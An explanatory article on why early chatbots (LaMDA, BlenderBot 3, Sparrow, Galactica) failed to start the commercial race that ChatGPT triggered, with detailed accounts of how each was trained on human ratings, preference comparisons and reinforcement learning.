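# Chatbots before ChatGPT: why LaMDA, BlenderBot 3, Sparrow and Galactica did not start a race

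## The four systems, ChatGPT, and what counts as starting a race

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that converses with people in ordinary written language. The San Francisco company OpenAI opened it to the public on 30 November 2022. Larger companies already had comparable systems. Google had LaMDA, and DeepMind, the London laboratory Google bought in 2014, had Sparrow. Meta, the company behind Facebook, had put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 and a science model called Galactica on the open web. No rival is known to have changed course because of any of these systems, but ChatGPT made rivals change course within weeks. The surge of public use and investment that followed is now called the AI boom.

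For a model to start a commercial race, a company has to train it and decide to release it, the public has to take to it, and rivals have to respond. Each of the four earlier systems stopped at one of these steps, though not all at the same one.

### The systems

LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, is the oldest of the four. Google announced it on 18 May 2021 (The Next Web, 2021). The largest version had 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and the usual rough measure of its size), and *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes training it on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text. Google (2021) hoped to build its conversational abilities into Assistant, Search and Workspace. The public could not try it until 25 August 2022, when Google began admitting small groups of US users who had asked for access,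 according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). Those users were limited to three set exercises: describing an imagined place, breaking a goal into subtasks, and chatting about dogs (9to5Google, *Google opens AI Test Kitchen waitlist registration as gradual US rollout starts*).

Meta released BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters. The chatbot could search the internet and store notes on what a user had said earlier, such as "I have a black cat". Meta put it on a public website for adults in the United States and also released the model to other researchers (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). The site was a research demo for gathering data, not a product. Meta wanted conversations with real users because paid workers were costly and might not share the public's interests. The site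 had collected 70,000 conversations within days, according to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022).

Sparrow followed on 22 September 2022. DeepMind built it from Chinchilla, its own 70-billion-parameter language model, to answer factual questions, look things up with Google Search and show the user its evidence. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was also trained to follow 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice. Its users were study participants. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) called it a "research model and proof of concept". Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said it was not ready to deploy, as reported in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*.

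Galactica was a model for scientific writing, not a chatbot. It had 120 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 48 million papers, textbooks and lecture notes, along with code, chemical formulas and protein sequences. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) wanted it to write literature reviews and encyclopedia articles, suggest citations, and eventually replace search engines as the way people access scientific knowledge. Meta released a public demo in November 2022 and withdrew it after three days amid criticism of its inaccurate summaries, according to a news report on the blog Kowatek.

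OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. It made ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022, and did not disclose its size. OpenAI (2022) described the release as a free "research preview" meant to collect feedback, and offered up to $500 in credits for useful reports of the model's failures. ChatGPT was therefore also presented as a research demo, with much the same stated purpose as BlenderBot 3.

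| System | Announced | Developer | Size (parameters) | Purpose | Who could use it, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 18 May 2021 | Google | Up to 137 billion | Open-ended conversation, for later use in Google products | No open release before ChatGPT; small groups of US users, on request, from 25 August 2022 |
| BlenderBot 3 | 5 August 2022 | Meta | Up to 175 billion | Research on chatbots that learn from their users | US adults, on a public website, from launch; Meta left it up after complaints that month |
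| Sparrow | 22 September 2022 | DeepMind | 70 billion | Research on helpful, correct and harmless answers | Study participants only; no open release before ChatGPT |
| Galactica | November 2022 | Meta | Up to 120 billion | Summarising and writing science | Anyone on the web, for three days |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | OpenAI | Undisclosed | General assistant; gathering feedback | Anyone with an internet connection, free, with no end date |

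### From predicting text to answering people

All five systems began as base models. Engineers make a base model by training a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The model learns a great deal about language and the world, but engineers have not yet trained it to answer questions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

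The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses supplied by people. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had human trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Good examples are slow to write, but judging a response is much quicker, so developers also collect judgements, which they can ask for in two ways.

In an absolute rating, a rater judges one response by itself. Google's raters marked whether each of LaMDA's responses was sensible, specific and interesting. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of a user who says they love Eurovision. The reply "Me too" makes sense but fails on specificity because it would fit almost any conversation, while "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" passes. The first two labels can't distinguish between two responses that pass on both. Asked how to throw a ball, a model might reply that you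 pick it up and then throw it, which is sensible and specific but useless. Google added the "interesting" label to catch such cases.

A preference comparison addresses the ball problem directly. The rater sees two or more responses to the same message and picks the best one. Nobody has to specify in advance what makes it better.

Either kind of judgement can train a reward model, a second model that scores new responses as a person probably would. Developers can use it for reranking, where the chatbot writes several responses and shows only the one with the highest score. Reranking does not change the chatbot itself, so the choice is limited to responses it was already likely to write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Sparrow and ChatGPT were both trained using RLHF with preference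 comparisons. The teams behind LaMDA and BlenderBot 3, as Glaese and colleagues point out, used absolute ratings and no reinforcement learning.

### What a race is, and how ChatGPT started one

Companies are in a race when they move staff, money or launch dates in response to one another's releases. A chatbot can attract millions of users or a week of headlines without any competitor changing its plans. To show that a release started a race, one needs evidence that a rival made a substantial change to its plans and that the release was the reason. Two launches close together are weak evidence, since companies plan launches months ahead.

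ChatGPT's popularity surprised the people who built it. According to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), staff who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president reported that it reached a million users within five days.

The later counts conflict. The investment bank UBS estimated 57 million users by the end of December, a figure repeated in ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). UBS then estimated 100 million monthly users for January, with about 13 million visitors a day. Inquirer Business' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) traces the daily figure to the analytics firm Similarweb. But The New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the figures, reported just over 30 million users and roughly five million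 visits a day two months after launch. The two daily figures cannot both be right, since a site cannot have more visitors than visits. In an earlier post, Willison (2023) sided with the lower count because Similarweb estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. The 100 million figure is better known but probably less reliable.

The dispute hardly matters to the question of a race, though, because Google responded before any of these estimates for January existed. Its Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut, according to Khaleej Times. Management declared a "code red". Grant and Metz, working from a memo and an audio recording, reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to meet the threat, and that Google had reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments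 to develop and release AI products. A year later, The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) described the company's whole agenda changing in nine days.

At an all-hands meeting that December, however, Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, told staff that Google had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. The reassignments are a better guide to what the company was doing, and ChatGPT almost certainly prompted them. Google asked one of its AI teams in a memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", according to CNBC reporting quoted by O'Brien (2023) in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*.

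On 6 February 2023, Google announced a chatbot called Bard in Pichai's *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023). Minutes later Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, publicly confirmed an event for the next day. BGR's *Microsoft Announces Surprise Event For Tomorrow, One Day Before Google's AI Event* (2023) treated the event as a quick reply to Google, but Microsoft had sent out the invitations the week before, according to 9to5Google's *Following Google's Bard reveal, Microsoft confirms February 7 event*. If either company was reacting to the other's calendar that week, it was more likely Google.

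Neither product was open to everyone. Google first released Bard to "trusted testers", and it ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, which Google had announced more than twenty months earlier. Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chat-based version of its Bing search engine, with a waiting list. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the audience that "a race starts today" (Michigan Public, 2023).

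Bing is weaker evidence than Bard. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, and the new Bing ran on an OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search, so some of that work had probably begun before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be. The earnings calls that month are weaker evidence still. Fortune (2023) found technology executives eager to talk about AI to their investors, but that doesn't show that their companies had changed their plans. A New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews, excerpted in New Savanna's *Cage match in Valley 2* (2023), is better evidence that the reaction spread beyond Google. The reporters found the same pattern at other large companies, where fear of rogue chatbots and legal trouble had slowed work until ChatGPT appeared.

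Pichai has since said that Google was close to launching its own chatbot, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. He may be right, in which case ChatGPT only brought Google's launch forward, but that still counts as racing.

### Did the earlier systems move anyone?

Researchers had been competing. In 2020 Google published a chatbot called Meena, with about 3 billion parameters, and Meta (then still Facebook) released the first BlenderBot, with 9 billion. Each team measured its bot against earlier ones. The contest continued in later papers. Thoppilan and colleagues note that LaMDA had some fifty times as many parameters as Meena, while Shuster and colleagues complain that Google had released neither Meena nor LaMDA, which made it hard for outsiders to compare their own work with either or build on it. This rivalry over results and openness led to bigger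 models and better scores. Neither team describes a change in its company's product plans, though a research paper would be unlikely to report one.

Meta's and Google's launches in 2022 can each be explained without the other, although their timing resembles a race. LaMDA was in the news that summer because a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that it was sentient. Meta launched BlenderBot 3 in August, and Google opened its AI Test Kitchen twenty days later. But Google had previewed the Test Kitchen in May, before BlenderBot 3 was public, and Meta's researchers wanted a public demo for the data it would provide.

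The best evidence that Google had not responded to BlenderBot 3 or Sparrow is an interview from early November 2022, three months after BlenderBot 3 went on the open web and more than a month after Sparrow's paper came out. O'Brien quotes Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, as saying "no, not at this stage" on whether the company should let people produce AI text in bulk without controls. Ghahramani did not think it would be responsible for Google to be the one driving that. Within about six weeks, Google was reassigning teams.

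Galactica is harder to test by dates alone, since its demo and ChatGPT's launch fell in the same month. Google's memo, however, named ChatGPT.

According to the account that Willison summarises, OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. Fear of competitors therefore helped to set the launch date of the product that started the race. That fear concerned what others might release next, and it does not show that LaMDA, BlenderBot 3, Sparrow or Galactica had influenced OpenAI. Still, it suggests that at least one company was worried about its competitors before the public noticed anything.

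### Three explanations that could be wrong

Perhaps the earlier systems were simply worse, because their makers had trained them less effectively on human feedback. If so, a chatbot without preference comparisons and RLHF should disappoint ordinary users even when its base model is large, and they should notice an obvious difference when that training is added. A popular chatbot without that training would count against this explanation, as would a fair comparison in which the training made little difference. Sparrow already counts against it, because DeepMind used RLHF ten weeks before ChatGPT came out and no race followed.

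The cautious-release explanation is that the models were good enough but the companies would not let people use them. This easily accounts for Sparrow. The explanation predicts that LaMDA or Sparrow would have drawn a large public and alarmed competitors if opened to everyone in 2022. It also predicts that the systems that did reach the open web should have done better than those kept internal. Meta's two public demos, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica, count against that prediction, though only BlenderBot 3 was a chatbot.

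The remaining explanation is that the companies retreated after a public backlash from people who tried the systems and disliked or mocked what they saw. This requires public access, so it can't explain Sparrow and explains little about LaMDA. For Meta's systems, it implies that interest was building until criticism cut it off, and that ChatGPT escaped similar treatment because it made fewer or milder mistakes. If BlenderBot 3 stayed online through the criticism and still failed to catch on, or if ChatGPT made the same kinds of error and thrived anyway, then backlash did not make the difference. OpenAI conceded on launch day that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

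## Training without reinforcement learning: LaMDA, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

Google and Meta trained these three systems without reinforcement learning. Google collected thousands of rated conversations for LaMDA, and they greatly improved the model. Meta trained BlenderBot 3 mostly on examples to imitate and used no human ratings for Galactica.

### LaMDA

Google built LaMDA from a base model that was respectable by the standards of the time. Half of the pre-training text was conversations from public forums, and the rest came from Wikipedia, programming sites and other web pages. Training the largest version on all 1.56 trillion words took 1,024 of Google's own AI chips nearly 58 days. Thoppilan and colleagues estimate that this required 3.55 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than the 3.14 × 10²³ OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter base model of 2020.

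To improve the model's quality, Google then paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to hold 6,400 conversations with it, each 14 to 30 turns long, on any topic they liked. Thoppilan and colleagues give the total as 121,000 turns in their text and 61,000 in a table. The smaller number is almost exactly half the larger, so the table may count only LaMDA's turns.

Five other crowdworkers judged whether each response was sensible, specific and interesting, and a label counted if at least three of them said yes. A response that failed on sensibleness automatically failed on the other two. Sensibleness alone would have been a poor target, because a trivial program that replies "I don't know" to questions and "Ok" to everything else can score 70% on it.

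For safety, crowdworkers held another 8,000 conversations, some ordinary, some on sensitive topics, and some in which they tried to provoke harmful responses. Raters marked each response against a list of safety objectives. For groundedness, people looked up LaMDA's factual claims in a further 4,000 conversations and rewrote its responses to match what they found.

Google trained a single network both to write responses and to predict how people would rate them. The training examples for the second job consisted of a conversation, a response, the name of a quality such as "interesting", and the raters' verdict as a 1 or a 0. In use, LaMDA writes several candidate responses and estimates the probability that raters would say yes to each label. It first discards any candidate whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, then ranks the others by this formula:

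3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose LaMDA has written three candidates, with these invented probabilities:

| Response | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score | Passes the safety filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.2 | Yes |
| B | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.65 | Yes |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.4 | No |

C would score highest, but the safety filter has already removed it, so the user sees B. Raters would be more likely to call A sensible, but A is bland, and B scores enough higher on the other two labels to make up for that. Google gave sensibleness triple weight because that worked well in practice.

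Google also used the ratings to change how LaMDA wrote, which filtering and ranking cannot do. It scored 2.5 million turns of conversation from the pre-training data, kept the 800,000 that did well on safety and quality, and trained LaMDA to imitate them. Reinforcement learning would instead have rewarded LaMDA's own responses.

The last stage taught LaMDA to check its facts. Google gave it a search system, a calculator and a translator, then fine-tuned it with supervised learning on conversations in which crowdworkers had used the same tools to correct its drafts. Given a draft, LaMDA writes either a query for the tools or a reply to the user, and it can make several queries before replying.

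In one example, a user asked LaMDA what it thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft reply praised them and added that Gascoigne was one of the artists who inspired Miró. That is almost certainly false, since Gascoigne held no solo exhibition until the early 1970s and Miró's career ran from 1918 to the late 1960s. LaMDA searched for the two names together and got a page about Gascoigne that didn't mention Miró. It repeated the search and got the next result, a passage about her years practicing Japanese flower arrangement. The final reply dropped the claim about Miró, which the searches had neither supported nor disproved, and instead mentioned the flower arranging, with a link to the page.

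Thoppilan and colleagues measured what each stage added. They measured safety in conversations where people were trying to provoke the model, and groundedness only in responses that made factual claims.

| Share of responses rated | Base model (137 billion parameters) | After quality and safety training | Full LaMDA (137 billion) | Smallest full LaMDA (2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 81.8% |
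| Specific | 49.8% | 77.1% | 79.0% | 74.8% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 23.2% | 25.7% | 23.4% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 94.6% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| Grounded | 57.9% | 67.9% | 73.2% | 53.0% |
| Informative (makes a supported factual claim) | 41.3% | 50.5% | 62.3% | 41.8% |

Size alone would not have produced these big gains. Increasing the base model from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised sensibleness only from 76.6% to 80.2%. The 2-billion-parameter LaMDA beat the 137-billion-parameter base model on everything except groundedness, so absolute ratings, a safety filter and some demonstrations improved most of these measures more than making the model nearly seventy times larger did.

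LaMDA still fell well short of people on safety and groundedness. More than a quarter of its responses that made factual claims had no known source to support them, and crowdworkers with search tools did far better. LaMDA beat the crowdworkers on interestingness, but they were easy to beat because Google had neither trained them nor paid them extra to write interesting replies.

A smaller test came closer to measuring what people want from an assistant. Google had LaMDA play two roles, Mount Everest answering questions about itself and a music recommender, and asked crowdworkers whether each message was correct and useful. They judged 65% of LaMDA's Everest messages helpful, against 18% for the base model. For music, the figures were 57% and 31%. More than a third of LaMDA's messages still failed the test, but training had made it much more helpful, even though none of the ratings used in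 training had asked about helpfulness.

Some of LaMDA's remaining faults would have irritated anyone trying to get work done. It sometimes promised repeatedly to answer a question later, tried to end the conversation early, or made up details about the user. It could also contradict a correct answer it had just given. Asked when Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon, it correctly replied that there was no evidence he ever had. A few messages later it claimed he had brought back moon rocks.

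### BlenderBot 3

BlenderBot 3's largest version started from OPT-175B, a base model that Meta had released to researchers earlier in 2022. OPT-175B had more parameters than LaMDA, but its pre-training dataset was far smaller, at about 180 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) against LaMDA's 2.81 trillion. It also did badly in exams. In Taylor and colleagues' comparison for the Galactica paper, it scored 27.7% on high-school biology, barely better than guessing among four options, while Chinchilla, the base model for DeepMind's Sparrow, scored 80.3%. If BlenderBot 3 disappointed people, its base model could be as much the reason as its training on human feedback.

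BlenderBot 3 goes through several steps before it replies, and a single network carries out nearly all of them. A code in the input marks which step the network should perform. Suppose a user asks who won this year's Tour de France:

1. The network reads the latest message and outputs either "do search" or "do not search".
2. If the answer is "do search", it writes a query, which goes to a search engine called Mojeek.
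3. It copies out a relevant passage from the results. Meta trained this step on passages copied word for word, to discourage the model from making up facts.
4. It writes a reply using the conversation and the copied passage.

Memory has a parallel set of steps. The network outputs whether to consult its notes about the user, picks out a relevant one, and writes new notes as the conversation goes on. If it needs neither search nor memory, it takes a topic from the conversation and uses that to keep the reply relevant. A mistake in an early step can spoil everything after it, because a fluent answer based on the wrong search results will still be wrong.

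To teach the model all this, Shuster and colleagues assembled roughly 4 million examples, mostly from existing public datasets. The model learned when to search from collections of trivia questions. It learned to write queries and use the results from conversations between crowdworkers, some of whom had looked things up as they talked. For the replies, Meta used conversations between people playing invented characters, exchanges in which one person comforts another, and dialogues about practical tasks. More than a fifth of the reply examples came from LIGHT, a text adventure game with a medieval fantasy setting. Little of the training data resembled a request to an assistant to draft an email or explain code.

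The closest match was a new dataset by Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*. Crowdworkers suggested 1,108 tasks they might want a chatbot's help with, such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. Crowdworkers then attempted these tasks with small chatbots of about 3 billion parameters and marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If a reply was unsatisfactory, they described the problem in their own words and chose whether the chatbot had needed a better search query, should have paid more attention to the results, or had gone wrong in some other way. They then supplied a better query, the relevant passage, or a better reply, and the conversation continued from the corrected version so that a bad answer did not derail it. The experiment produced over 14,000 conversations.

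Xu and colleagues then compared different uses of the same feedback. They started with BlenderBot 2, which gave a good response 33.2% of the time. Training a reward model on the satisfactory/unsatisfactory marks and using it to rerank replies raised this to 36.1%. Training on the corrected replies gave 40.3%, and training on corrections to the individual steps gave 42.0%. The best result, 47.0%, combined those step-by-step corrections with a method called DIRECTOR, which uses the good and bad marks to steer the model word by word. Corrections to individual steps also gave the largest single gain for SeeKeR, another of Meta's chatbots. This is unsurprising because a correction contains much more information than a yes or no, though it also takes more of a person's time.

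The BlenderBot 3 that Meta released in August 2022 used the step-by-step corrections but not DIRECTOR. Its largest version did not rerank replies, because generating several candidates would have slowed the chatbot down. The good and bad marks Meta had collected therefore had little direct influence on it. The corrections were also a small part of the training, since the whole dataset that included them supplied only about 62,000 of the 4 million examples. LaMDA used human ratings much more heavily.

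BlenderBot 3's public website had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, with a menu of reasons for disliking a message, but Meta could use those responses only to train later versions. For safety, BlenderBot 3 relied on a separate classifier and a list of forbidden words, which checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If either looked unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject.

In one of three main human evaluations by Shuster and colleagues, crowdworkers gave Meta's BlenderBot 3 an average rating of 4.45 out of 5 after short conversations on general topics, compared with 4.11 for BlenderBot 2 and 4.32 for the original BlenderBot. Only the improvement over BlenderBot 2 was statistically significant. Crowdworkers found BlenderBot 3 knowledgeable in 46.4% of its messages, about three times as often as the original. But they found it engaging in 88.1% of messages, compared with 93.9%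 for the original.

The second evaluation used the practical tasks from the feedback dataset. Crowdworkers judged 64.8% of BlenderBot 3's responses good, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B given a few examples to guide it. The gap probably overstates BlenderBot 3's advantage, since it had trained on conversations about the same kind of task and OPT-175B had not. Even with that training, about a third of BlenderBot 3's responses were unsatisfactory, and the most common complaint was that it had made poor use of its search results.

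The third evaluation compared BlenderBot 3 with InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Meta asked both models for the latest news about people and subjects that had been in the headlines in July 2022, and had people compare the answers in pairs. These questions suited BlenderBot 3, which could search the web while InstructGPT could not. People chose BlenderBot 3's answer as more up to date 82% of the time and as more specific 76% of the time. Despite its advantage, the two were about even on truthfulness and interest, and people judged InstructGPT more sensible, by 57% to 43%. InstructGPT often answered that it hadn't heard anything lately, which is unhelpful but not false. BlenderBot 3 often copied text from the search results, including results that were wrong or out of date.

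### Galactica

For Galactica, Meta put its effort into the data. The collection held 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from scientific papers and most of the rest from code, encyclopedias and scientific databases. This was small for a model of Galactica's size, so Meta made more than four passes over it during training. Taylor and colleagues found that Galactica kept improving until the start of the fifth pass, although many researchers expected repetition to harm a model.

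They also marked up the text so that the model could learn the habits of scientific writing. Each citation gave the cited paper's title and an author's surname between a pair of markers. A user who wanted a reference could write a sentence, add the opening marker and let Galactica complete the citation. Galactica did this by predicting likely text, as it did for everything else it wrote, and did not look anything up.

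Taylor and colleagues took 1,869 passages from papers, removed the citation that followed each one, and asked Galactica to supply it. Galactica named the right paper 36.6% of the time, while the best of three search tools managed 8.2%. When asked for the paper that had introduced a particular machine-learning method or dataset, it was right 51.9% of the time. On a smaller set of concepts from other fields, it was right 69.1% of the time. A wrong answer might be a different real paper or a title that Galactica had made up, and the scores do not separate the two. Taylor and colleagues had also tried identifying papers by code numbers instead of titles. They found that titles gave more accurate citations but led smaller models to hallucinate more.

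Galactica had no training on human ratings and no separate stage of supervised fine-tuning. Instead, Meta mixed task prompts, which are questions or instructions with their answers, into the pre-training data to make the model useful for common tasks without narrowing its abilities. These prompts made up 0.3% of the collection, and about three-quarters of the prompt data concerned the properties of chemicals. The collection included 5 million tokens of example dialogue, or about one token in every 21,000. Taylor and colleagues thought that fine-tuning Galactica on instructions would probably help, but left it for later work.

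Galactica's benchmark results were good for 2022. It correctly wrote 68.2% of 434 well-known equations when given their names, compared with 49.0% for the latest version of GPT-3. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 20.4%, more than twice the score of PaLM, a Google model over four times its size. A version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text scored 33.6%. Galactica also set a record of 77.6% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, although Meta had included that benchmark's training questions in the pre-training data.

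Galactica did much worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. It scored 26%, slightly above OPT-175B's 21%. Taylor and colleagues concluded that poor data could not be the only reason language models struggle with the test, since they had carefully chosen Galactica's training data.

Nearly all of these tests have answers that are either right or wrong. None of the main evaluations had scientists check Galactica's literature reviews or encyclopedia articles for errors, even though Taylor and colleagues hoped it would write them. A model can reproduce many equations correctly and still write a page of confident prose with several false statements. Human ratings of whole answers might have exposed such errors before release.

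### What a comparison adds to a rating

Glaese and colleagues wrote that neither the LaMDA team nor the BlenderBot 3 team had collected preference comparisons for training or evaluation. They were right about training, but Meta did collect preference comparisons for evaluation when it tested BlenderBot 3 against InstructGPT on news.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the method, gives a real example in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second, a single choice that covered both accuracy and caution. Under LaMDA's quality labels, both answers could pass as sensible and specific, and neither is very interesting, so LaMDA would need its separate fact-checking step to tell them apart.

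LaMDA's labels also left out usefulness. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. One response explains how to blot the stain and what to put on it. Another explains that wine gets its colour from the same family of pigments as blueberries. Most people would choose the first, but both are sensible and specific, and the second may well be more interesting, so LaMDA's formula could rank it higher.

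If Google had added a "helpful" label, it would have had to decide how much weight to give helpfulness relative to interest or specificity, just as it had to choose the triple weight for sensibleness. When raters compare responses instead, their choices settle those trade-offs. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) gives a similar reason for using comparisons in tasks such as summarising and dialogue, where the quality of a response depends on several things at once and is hard for people to score with a single number.

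Comparisons also avoid some of the disagreement between raters. A strict rater and a lenient one may give the same response different marks out of ten, but still agree on which of two responses is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people generally find comparisons easier than ratings, and that comparisons are less biased and more consistent.

To train a reward model on comparisons, developers usually assume that each response has a hidden score. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, then the probability that a rater prefers A is

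1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

With equal scores, the probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A is ahead by 1 and to about 88% if A is ahead by 2. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged.

LaMDA's scores also ran on a continuous scale, so they could separate two responses that raters would both have passed. However, they did not measure which response raters would prefer. If P(sensible) is 0.99 for one response and 0.95 for another, raters are slightly more likely to call the first one sensible, but they would not necessarily like it better.

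Comparisons cannot show whether either response is good enough. If both contain dangerous medical advice, the rater still picks one, and the reward model learns to score it higher. A safety filter needs an absolute judgement, because it has to reject every candidate if all of them are unsafe. LaMDA's yes-or-no safety labels suited that purpose, although Thoppilan and colleagues admitted that the labels were too coarse to show how bad an unsafe response was. DeepMind used both kinds of judgement for Sparrow, with comparisons for general quality and separate ratings for whether it had broken a rule.

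A comparison also provides little information for the effort of reading two responses, and developers often discard some of it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes how they reduce rankings to pairs of "chosen" and "rejected" responses, which don't record how much better the chosen response was. Meta's experiments with corrections suggest that a person can teach a model more by writing a better answer than by only marking the original one bad.

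Absolute ratings also improved BlenderBot 3 after its release. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) combined the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks with crowdworkers' judgements to train a reward model that labelled messages good or bad. They then trained the chatbot to make good responses more likely and bad ones less likely, without the kind of comparisons or reinforcement learning used to train ChatGPT. In their tests, the share of good responses rose from 85.3% to 94.4%. Meta published the result in June 2023, more than six months after ChatGPT came out.

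## Training with reinforcement learning: Sparrow and ChatGPT

Sparrow is the better documented of the two chatbots trained with RLHF. DeepMind published Sparrow's rules, the amount of data used to build it and its test results. OpenAI published little about ChatGPT beyond a short launch post, in which it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, the model Meta had compared with BlenderBot 3. A long paper from March 2022 describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT.

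### Sparrow's rules and the people who tested them

DeepMind started by giving Chinchilla a prompt, which is text placed before every conversation for the model to continue. The prompt describes an assistant called Sparrow that is "respectful, polite and inclusive", then gives a sample conversation in which Sparrow behaves well, such as by recommending that a user with a tingling leg ask a doctor. The prompt makes Chinchilla act like an assistant without changing its parameters. Glaese and colleagues found that the prompted model rarely produced harmful language unless a user tried to provoke it, but often broke their rules on being helpful and correct.

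Eighteen of Sparrow's 23 rules forbid particular kinds of statement, such as threats, stereotypes, conspiracy theories, medical advice, and claims to have a body or feelings. Four are about helpfulness: Sparrow must make sense, stay on topic, answer the user's question and not repeat itself. The last is a general rule against harmful statements. DeepMind chose the rules to test its method and warned that they would need a lot more work before real-world use.

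DeepMind then gave paid participants two tasks. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible next messages, usually four. The model had written two of the four directly and two after a Google search, so the choices also showed whether searching had helped. The chosen message became part of the conversation, and the participant then picked the one to follow it. Participants chose among possible user messages as well as Sparrow's replies, which later allowed Sparrow to play the user.

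In the other, adversarial task, participants saw a single rule, such as "Do not make assumptions about the user", and tried to get Sparrow to break it. They then marked whether they had succeeded. DeepMind collected 14,576 of these conversations. It also had about 73,000 preference comparisons, nearly a third of which it reused from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind model that answered single questions with quotations.

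Participants often disagreed about which response was best, agreeing 67% of the time when they chose among three. The researchers also had trouble judging responses. In one conversation, a user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend and then said they wanted someone kind and caring, like Sparrow. Sparrow replied that it couldn't feel love and was clearly not male. One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman, but withdrew the objection after a colleague pointed out that it hadn't. Another thought Sparrow should have made clear that it had no gender.

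To test whether specific rules helped, DeepMind collected 538 conversations in which people tried to make the model break a specific rule and 540 in which they tried to get it to say something harmful. People given a specific rule were better at getting the model to break it. Few of the others asked for financial advice, for example, even though their instructions listed it. Raters also agreed more about whether a conversation had broken any specific rule (0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether it was harmful in general (0.37).

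Using specific rules also reduced the amount of data needed. A model that checked each rule separately identified rule-breaking conversations more accurately than a general safety classifier, even with half as many training examples. LaMDA's raters had also labeled individual safety objectives, but Google did not use those separate labels to filter responses.

### From judgements to a reward

DeepMind trained two kinds of reward model, both starting from Chinchilla. The preference model assigns each response a hidden score, using the assumption about raters' choices described earlier. DeepMind also let participants mark all the responses in a comparison as bad, which pushed their scores below zero. It added a response from an unrelated conversation to each comparison to teach the model to penalise off-topic answers.

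The rule model takes a conversation and the text of one rule as input, then estimates the probability that Sparrow has followed that rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can be used for all 23 rules.

Before reinforcement learning, DeepMind used supervised fine-tuning to make Chinchilla imitate responses that participants had preferred, along with good responses from adversarial conversations in which the model had kept the rules. Reinforcement learning then repeated these steps:

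1. Take an unfinished conversation from a pool. The pool initially held questions from Reddit, real conversations cut off partway through, and hostile questions written by Chinchilla.
2. Have Sparrow write the next message, as the user or the assistant, or write a search query.
3. Score the message. An assistant message earns its preference score plus the average of its rule scores, after rescaling to make the two comparable. It loses a little for each token, to encourage short answers, and a lot for bad formatting.
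4. Adjust Sparrow's parameters to make high-scoring messages more likely.
5. If the message is properly formatted and scores above a minimum, return the longer conversation to the pool.

The last step makes this self-play. Sparrow can write both sides of a conversation for up to 12 messages, so DeepMind doesn't need a person to write each one.

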